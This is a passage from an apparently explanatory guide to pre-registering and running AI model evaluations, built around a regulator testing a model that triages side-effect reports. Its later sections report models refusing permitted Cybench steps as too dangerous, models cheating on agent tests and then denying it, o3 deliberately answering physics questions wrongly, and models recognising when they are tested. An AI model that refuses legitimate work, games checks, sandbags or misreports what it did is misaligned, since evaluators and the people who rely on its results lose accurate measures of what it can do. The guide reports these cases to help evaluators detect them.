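| Inconclusive | Any other result. Staff keep sorting, and the custodian runs one retest on 1,950 reserve reports, allowing up to 12 serious misses. If the model does not pass, the regulator rejects this version |
| Exploratory | Separate results for patients' and professionals' reports |
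| Deviations | Only for faults that stop the run. The custodian logs the date, the reason and who had seen any results. If the supplier withdraws this version, the plan lapses |
| Access | The panel sees no staff labels or model output. The team and the supplier see no held-out results until the custodian publishes the verdict |

### What registration prevents

Without a plan, the analyst could still make several reasonable choices after seeing the results. They could include or exclude scanned letters. They could count reports without a usable label as errors, drop them, or use the staff's label. They could use the panel's first labels or its rechecked ones, and the model's first response or the most common of five. These choices allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 defensible analyses, and a determined supporter of the model could report only one that passes.

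Trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result is called p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink, whose laboratory at Cornell published popular findings about eating, such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had frequently sliced and reanalysed its data until an effect appeared, and eighteen papers were retracted. Registration guards against p-hacking and also against presenting a hypothesis that the data suggested as one the researchers had held from the start.

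Vaccaro lists 31 choices open to researchers who run experiments on AI agents, in seven groups.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Family, version, temperature, computing budget |
| Setting up its environment | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Writing the prompt | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks, cases, number of responses |
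| Processing the responses | Reading out answers, refusals, retries |
| Analysing the data | Outcome measure, statistical test, outliers |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot studies to mention |

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Scores ranged from clearly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present this as a check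 on robustness.

The range exaggerates the problem somewhat. The extremes of 2,430 estimates would be far apart by chance alone, and some of the spread may be real, since a model may anchor on one question but not another. Half of the versions differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. But someone searching for a publishable result can exploit chance and real variation equally well, and each extra version costs only a few cents.

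### Where registration falls in the process

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a step-by-step protocol aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams without an evaluation routine of their own. It has six phases:

1. Goals and objectives
2. Evaluation design, including how to analyse the data
3. Project plan, ending with pre-registration (step 3.2)
4. Data collection, including pilot tests
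5. Data analysis
6. Conclusions and review, ending with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan (step 6.4)

The registration can be public, private, or open only to a review board or another trusted party. Evaluators may go back to an earlier phase at any time, as long as the original registration stays on record.

Pilot tests come after registration, and step 5.1 invites evaluators to explore the data, look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan. This flexibility is sensible for a team trying to understand a system, but in a test with a pass mark it lets evaluators change the analysis after seeing the data, which registration was supposed to prevent. The regulator therefore runs its pilot tests on development reports before it registers, and treats any analysis devised later as exploratory.

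Official guidance is less detailed on this point. NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, NIST has opened other drafts for comment, including *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for planning an assessment around an organisation's objectives.

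The International Network's guide of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft but leaves out the interpretation of results. It calls pre-registration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. Drafting reports early is a good idea because it forces evaluators to write down what they would conclude from a bad result. However, the definition doesn't mention a time-stamp or a public copy, so a team could follow it fully and outsiders would still be unable to check that it had.

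An outside auditor with access to a company's computing logs could check whether the company ran the test before it registered the plan, which no registry can establish. Some researchers want auditors to have secure access to non-public information so that they can verify frontier developers' safety claims, at one of four levels of assurance.

### When the model already exists

Pre-registration is easier to fake for a language model than for a drug trial, where no data exist when the investigators register. A model that is already on sale can answer a public benchmark in an hour, so an evaluator can run it in secret, find the prompt that gives the desired result, register that prompt and then pretend to run the test. Carro and colleagues call this post-registration. They argue that outside review discourages it, because a reviewer may require a small change to the plan, and the secret results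 then no longer match. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare that they have not started collecting data, but neither measure stops someone who is determined to lie.

Thomas and colleagues propose registering the plan before the model it will use is released, so that nobody can have run it on that model already. Researchers perfect their procedure on current models, register it with a precise description of which future models qualify, and then use the first qualifying model released. They can set conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, provided a third party could tell whether a new model meets them.

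To test this, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any sizeable share of "AI" labels is false. In the other, models compared the food diaries that 100 people kept on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The team tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings, some of which steered the model towards the false finding. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged that the second day had fewer calories in at least 53% of pairs.

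The main analysis used 20 models from four companies. In the review task, 17 of 23 successful hacks (73.9%) failed on the next model released, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. When the researchers simulated a cheat who chose the most promising configuration, the protection fell in some settings but stayed at 60% or more.

The threshold in the diary task was very low. A fair coin tossed 100 times has about a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times, so many of the 44 "hacks" may have been luck. By my count from the published results, about 24% of all usable diary results met the threshold. A configuration that had fooled one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to fool the next, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But the researcher would still have had roughly a one-in-four chance of a false finding, and only a stricter threshold would reduce that.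 In the review task, about 12% of all results met the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a successful hack. Some prompts evidently biased several models in the same direction, and waiting for a new model protects less well against such prompts.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering their study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% Wilson interval for that failure rate is wide, from about 49% to 97%. The researchers disclose in a footnote that GPT 5.4 was missing from the registration's list of pilot models.

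Using a newer model would not have been enough alone, because at least one configuration could still hack four of the six models released after the registration, and a researcher free to search would have found it. The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When the researchers built a true difference into the diaries, the next model detected it about as often as the same model did on a second measurement. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

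This remedy suits research in which a language model is the measuring instrument, such as a judge that scores summaries. It doesn't suit the medicines regulator, which wants to evaluate one particular model and can't substitute the next one. The regulator gets similar protection because the custodian holds the 640 reports and the panel has not labelled them yet. Even someone who secretly obtained the reports and ran the model on them could not score the results. A company testing its own new model can register while the model is still in training, although it will already have early versions to try.

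### Time-stamps, hashes and sealed plans

A date on the regulator's own computer proves little, since the regulator could change it. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted add a date that the researchers do not control. That date shows that the plan existed by then, but not that it was written before the test.

Some plans can't be made public before the test. The plan for a biological weapons test may describe steps that a malicious reader is missing, and a developer who knows the tasks in advance may train its model on them. The evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, the same kind of code that the custodian uses to protect the held-out reports. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. A match shows that the plan hasn't changed, because in practice nobody can write a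 different plan with the same hash.

The evaluator should add a long random string to the plan before computing the hash. Otherwise, a reader who knows everything in the plan except the threshold could discover it by hashing the plan with each possible threshold until the result matched the published hash.

Hashing doesn't stop a company from publishing hashes of ten contradictory plans and later revealing only the one its results satisfied. Ordinary registrations have the same weakness, though Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-identical submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. An evaluator using hashes could number its commitments and promise a release date for each, so that others would notice a missing plan.

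When a trusted third party is available, depositing the full plan with them is better than relying on a hash, because they can read the plan, object if it is vague, and compare it with the final report, even if the public never sees either. The evaluator can still publish the parts that pose no danger, which usually include the decision rule, the sample size and the consequences of each result, and keep the tasks sealed.

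### What registration changed in other fields

Psychology took up registration after a crisis. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated published experiments in the field. According to Vaccaro's summary, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeats found effects about half as large. These results show that psychology badly needed a remedy, but they don't show that registration is the right one.

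The evidence is mixed on whether registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Vaccaro writes that they tend to, citing three studies. But one of these, by van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found no such difference, though the registered studies tended to have larger samples. Another examined registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Registered reports remove both the journal's preference for positive findings and the researcher's freedom to search for them, so they can't show the effect of registration alone. In medicine, large heart trials had fewer positive results after registration, but cancer trials showed no such difference.

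Registering a plan lets readers see which analysis came first, but they can use that information only if the plan is precise and someone checks it. Registration by itself therefore doesn't guarantee more reliable results.

### Objections to registration

Horton and colleagues argue that it is hard to see the benefit of registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro, who cites this argument, replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, since others can repeat the version that worked but learn nothing about the ones that failed.

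Writing the plan will take the regulator perhaps a week or two. But the panel will spend far longer labelling reports, and discovering a missing rule halfway through would waste some of that work. The regulator can also reuse the plan for the next test, changing little more than the version number and the reports. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration partly to speed up its evaluations.

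A fixed plan can turn out to be wrong, and following it anyway would be foolish. Evaluators can reduce this risk by registering conditional rules. Vaccaro gives the example of running a pilot, then using harder items if accuracy exceeds 90% or longer context if it falls below 20%. Evaluators can make other changes if they disclose them. They can also explore the data freely, then test anything surprising in a new registered study.

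Vague plans are a bigger problem than rigid ones. "We will compare the model with staff using appropriate statistical methods" can be time-stamped like any other plan, but it permits all 24 of the analyses described earlier. A registry that accepts any plan does not screen out vague ones, so someone outside the project has to read the plan before it is final. The regulator gives its draft to a statistician, along with three sets of invented results, and asks for a verdict on each. If the statistician has to ask a question, the regulator adds a sentence to the plan to answer it.

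A precise plan helps only if someone compares it with the report. Evaluators may change the outcome measure without saying so, and readers rarely look up the registration. The regulator therefore asks the custodian, who holds both the plan and the log of runs, to publish a field-by-field comparison of the two alongside the result.

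## Running the test and interpreting the result

The custodian now has the registered plan, the 640 sealed reports and the panel's labels. Running the model on the reports takes about an hour. Most mistakes that spoil tests happen before the run, because nobody checks the code, or after it, because people want a particular result.

### Rehearsing and freezing the code

The team first does a trial run on the 500 development reports, with the code, instructions and settings the custodian will use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises starting with a small run and enlarging it only once the results and logs look right.

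A rehearsal on twenty reports can expose a serious fault. For example, if the code finds the model's label by searching its response for the word "urgent", it will count "not urgent" as urgent and record hundreds of false alarms in the final run that the model didn't make. This takes a minute to fix during the rehearsal, but the same fix after the final run would look like an attempt to improve a bad result.

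The rehearsal should also test the logging. The International Network wants evaluators to keep every input and response, along with the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code. It also wants each log marked as a debugging run, a development run or the final test, so that nobody later confuses the three.

The team then freezes the code, and the custodian records its hash. Some evaluation software displays a running score, so the custodian turns that display off and doesn't compare any labels with the panel's until the run is complete. When the supplier's server fails after 212 reports, the custodian can resume at report 213 and log the interruption without anyone suspecting that the score influenced the decision to resume.

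### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model received, wrote and did. Reading transcripts can show that a score doesn't mean what it seems to. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unexpectedly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges. In the transcripts, the model sometimes refused to carry out key steps, calling them too dangerous, or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways.

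Flaws in the test itself can also cause a low score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where models act as customer service agents for an airline. Excluding those tasks raised the models' average chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task from 20.8% to 40.0%, because models almost never passed the excluded tasks five times in a row. But Kirgis and colleagues developed their method by looking at tasks that nearly every model failed, so they were more likely to find errors that had lowered scores than errors that had raised them. An evaluator who wants a fair correction should read successes as carefully as failures.

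In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts an evaluator must check, without finding a fault, to rule out one that affects 5% or more of them. A person who detects 80% of faults must read about 75 transcripts, and an AI scanner that detects half must check about 120. Both figures follow from the rule of three, since 3/(0.8 × 75) and 3/(0.5 × 120) are both 5%.

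Their own scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading at random would probably have missed. The scanners also failed to detect some cases, and their accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. The people checking the final results could see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

Before scoring, the regulator's custodian reads 75 randomly chosen responses with the panel's labels hidden. The custodian looks particularly for refusals, because the reports sometimes describe overdoses, and also checks for scanned letters that reached the model with pages missing.

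### Models that cheat

Models with access to tools sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for such cases. One test required models to exploit a particular software fault on a server, but in 4.8% of the logs they passed by crashing the server another way, such as by flooding it with random data. On Cybench, models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the logs. These figures are lower bounds, and CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

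Later models cheated far more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a post for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not genuine. Stern instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

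An evaluator can't assume that one model's rate of cheating applies to another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers ordinary tasks rather than hacking, found that in late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any agent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest.

The plan therefore needs a rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The technology news site eWeek reported in July 2026 that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR considered none of the values reliable.

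When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible precaution for a buyer. But in a test for dangerous abilities, the same rule could make a capable model look harmless, so the evaluator should close the loophole and run those tasks again.

### Which faults justify a rerun

The regulator registered a strict rule that allows a change only if a fault stops the run. A longer test with tools and many steps needs a fuller list of faults that allow a change.

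| What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The server failed partway through | Resume with the next item |
| Some inputs arrived cut off or corrupted | Rerun every affected item, including those the model got right |
| The provider served the wrong version or settings | Discard the whole run and repeat it |
| The code misread valid responses | Correct the code and rescore all the saved responses |
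| A tool that the task requires was missing | Restore it and rerun every task that requires it |
| The model refused, ran out of permitted time or gave a poor answer | Keep the result and score it by the plan's rule |

The first five are faults in the test, and the last is the model's own performance. The person who decides should see the error logs but not the scores or reference answers, and should apply the decision to every affected item. The evaluator then replaces the old result with the new one, even if the new one is worse, but keeps a record of both.

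Rerunning only the failures would inflate the score even if nothing was wrong with the first run. Suppose, as in the sample-size calculation, that the model's label varies between runs on 10% of the reports and is right half the time on those. The model will then get about 5% of all reports wrong by chance. Rerunning every mismatch would correct about half of these errors and raise the score by about 2.5 points.

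Sometimes the evaluator discovers a fault only after seeing the score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project found a major bug in the software around one of its agents after completing the agent's runs, and removed those results from its analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, until early March 2026, METR's time-horizon calculation included an unintended penalty that shifted the estimates. The evaluator should publish the original figure, the corrected one and the reason for the change. The evaluator should also recheck for errors in both directions, as with the panel's labels.

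### Several comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real difference. Suppose the regulator also checks whether the model beats the staff on each of four kinds of report. If there is no real difference on any of the four and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if there were no difference) from smallest to largest. With four comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats the differences in that comparison and all later ones as unproven.

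If the four p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass because they are below 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third is above 0.025, so the analyst stops there. Under the simpler Bonferroni correction, the threshold would be 0.0125 for all four, and only the first would pass. Holm's method gives the same protection and never passes fewer results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for this purpose.

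The correction is worth the extra items it requires when any one of several results could count as a success. Detecting a difference at the 0.0125 level with 80% power takes about 42% more items than at the 0.05 level. The regulator doesn't need the correction for its two thresholds, because the model has to meet both, so the second threshold gives it no extra chance to pass. An evaluator who names one primary outcome in advance, as OpenAI could have done in its 2024 biology study, doesn't need it either.

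### Early looks

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If an evaluator looks five times at equal intervals, tests at the 5% level each time and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 14%. It would be 23% if the looks were independent, but each one includes the data from the previous looks. For the regulator, five looks would raise the chance of passing a model exactly at the margin from 2.5% to about 7%.

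Medical researchers often plan interim analyses with stricter limits. Two common sets of limits keep the overall rate at 5% over five looks:

| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but the evaluator must plan for about 23% more items to keep 80% power. O'Brien and Fleming's limits need only about 3% more, because they reserve nearly all of the permitted error for the final analysis. Either can be worthwhile when each item takes hours of expert time and a clear early result would save many of those hours. The regulator would save no expert time, because its panel finishes labelling before the model runs.

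Checking the results partway through a test doesn't increase the chance of wrongly approving the system if the only reason to stop early is harm. The Swedish mammography trial did a safety check like this after 80,000 women.

Some methods remain valid whenever the evaluator chooses to stop. One works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the model and staff are equally good. A gambler starts with one euro. Each time exactly one of the two is right about a report, the gambler stakes 20% of the current sum on the model, gaining that amount if the model was right and losing it if the staff were. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The evaluator can check the sum after every report and reject the claim once it reaches 20 euros. If the model is right on 50 of the first 76 reports where exactly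 one of the two is right, the gambler has more than 27 euros.

This freedom makes the confidence interval wider. With one common method, the interval is at least 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one, and matching the ordinary width takes more than twice as many items. That is too many for a single test of fixed size, but reasonable for monitoring a system after adoption, when staff will look at the figures every week and don't know in advance when they will want to act.

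### The regulator's result

The model returned a usable label for all 640 reports. The custodian compared both sets of labels with the panel's:

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 466 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 58 | 46 |

The model agreed with the panel on 536 of the 640 reports (83.8%), and the staff agreed with the panel on 524 (81.9%). Only the model was right on 70 reports and only the staff on 58, so the difference is (70 − 58)/640, or 1.9 points. Those 128 reports are 20% of the total, as expected from the pilot, so the standard error is about 1.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to +5.3.

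The whole interval lies above −5, so the model meets the first threshold. The interval also contains zero, so the test doesn't show that the model is better than the staff. Its upper end is above 5, so the test doesn't show that the two are equivalent within 5 points either.

The panel found 128 urgent reports. The model marked three of them routine, and the experts confirmed all three misses in their blind recheck. The observed rate is 3/640, or 0.47%, less than half the 1% ceiling. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.2%, and the plan allows at most two misses, so the model has not met the second threshold. Because it had fewer than 12 misses, the registered verdict is "inconclusive".

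### The argument over the third miss

The head of the department will not like this verdict, and has a good argument for raising the ceiling to 1.25% and starting to use the model on Monday. The staff missed 39 of the same 128 urgent reports. If the panel needs three months to label the reserve set, about 10,000 reports will arrive in the meantime. At the observed rates, the staff will miss about 610 urgent ones, while the model would have missed about 47.

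The regulator already knew how often its staff missed urgent reports when it chose the 1% ceiling. It set a stricter standard for the model because a model may miss every report of the same reaction. Three misses in 640 do not reduce that concern, and the only new information is that the model did not pass. If the rule had allowed three misses, a model exactly at the 1% ceiling would have passed about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A regulator that raises the limit to three after seeing three misses would presumably have raised it to four after seeing four, so it would have no effective ceiling.

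The custodian should run the retest as registered, on 1,950 reserve reports with up to 12 misses allowed. If the model's true miss rate is 0.47%, it has about an 87% chance of meeting the 1% ceiling. The regulator should not decide now to pool the two samples, because that would allow 14 misses in the retest instead of 12. If it comes to believe that 1% was the wrong ceiling, it can argue publicly for another, register it and test the model against it on reports that nobody has scored yet.

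It can also consider using the model differently, without changing the ceiling. Staff could still label every report first, without seeing the model's label, and the model could then flag the reports it had labelled urgent but staff had marked routine. There were 94 of these in the 640 reports, of which 37 were urgent and 57 were not. Over 10,000 reports, about 1,500 more would get urgent treatment, and about 580 of those would be urgent reports that staff had missed. At an hour per false alarm, the rest would take about 890 hours.

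That trade-off looks worthwhile, but nobody pre-registered this analysis, so it is exploratory. Staff may also become careless if they know that a machine checks their work. The regulator should register this use as a separate decision and measure the accuracy of the staff's first labels for as long as the arrangement continues. It must not describe the arrangement as approval of the model, because the model was not approved.

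### What the report has to contain

Readers need enough information about a test to challenge the evaluator's conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* was written for tests of chemical and biological dangers, but most of its checklist would suit the regulator. The checklist includes the number and type of test items, an example item with a response, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, how the graders worked and how often they agreed, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the baseline.

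*STREAM* also includes less familiar questions about interpretation. Developers should state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. They should also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, predict near-term performance, and disclose how long they had to interpret the results before deployment. This time matters because a team that received its results the evening before a launch can't have read many transcripts. If details are dangerous to publish, developers can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. *STREAM* covers only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can satisfy the standard if it is well reported.

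Most published results fall far short of this. Besides the missing settings described earlier, Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark's documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields in their scheme, though the software that collected the information may have caused some of the gaps. More worryingly, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A single reported score may therefore be hard to reproduce even if its confidence interval is narrow, and Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers report any uncertainty.

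Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds two things that an average hides: whether a model fails on the same items every time, and how serious its failures are. A model that always fails on handwritten reports is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because staff can handle those reports themselves. The regulator can learn how consistent the failures are from five runs on its development reports, and its count of serious misses partly covers how serious they are.

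The regulator's summary could read as follows:

> We tested one version of the model on 640 randomly chosen reports. It agreed with our experts on 83.8%, compared with 81.9% for staff (difference 1.9 points, 95% interval −1.6 to 5.3). This meets our requirement that the model be no more than 5 points worse than staff, but does not show that it is better. It marked three urgent reports as routine. We had allowed two, so the result is inconclusive and staff will continue to sort reports until we complete one more test. The run was interrupted once, before anyone had seen a score.

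### How long the result holds

The result applies to the version the custodian tested. A supplier can replace that version, and a provider can change how it runs the same model, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The International Network warns that such changes are hard to detect from overall scores.

The regulator can check for them by running the model on its 500 development reports every week and comparing the labels with those from the week of the test. If 10% of the labels vary at random, two runs should differ on about 25 reports, give or take 7. If they differ on 40, something has probably changed, and the regulator should find out what before it relies on the model again. It should also run a new test on each new version of the model.

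Readers of published research face a longer delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 academic papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-5 scores 150, was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

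That figure may be too high. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may choose newer models, so the true figure for all papers could lie anywhere between the two. Either way, the models were already behind before the papers were published. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

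Gringras and Salahshoor point out that an old model's result may still hold for newer ones. But if the regulator's model fails its retest, the regulator should report that this version failed in, say, October, rather than that AI cannot sort side-effect reports.

### Models that recognise a test

A result also depends on the model behaving the same way in the test as in real use. Some models can use small clues to distinguish the two. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety benchmark, contained a file path that included the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only later that the models could read it.

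A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. METR uses monitors to catch deliberate underperformance as well as cheating, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Such monitors are most useful when a model writes its suspicions down. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open problem.

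Evaluators can remove obvious signs of a test, run the same tasks with and without them, and report how often the model mentioned being tested. If a model appears to have held back in a test for dangerous abilities, its low score is no longer evidence of safety. The evaluator should treat that test as inconclusive, and the safeguards should stay in place.

The medicines regulator has an easier task, because its held-out reports look exactly like the ones that arrive every day, and its instructions don't mention a test. If it adopts the model, it can have the panel label 50 randomly chosen new reports each month and compare the model's agreement with the 83.8% from the test. A month's sample can reveal only a large drop, but after a year the regulator will have 600 labelled reports.
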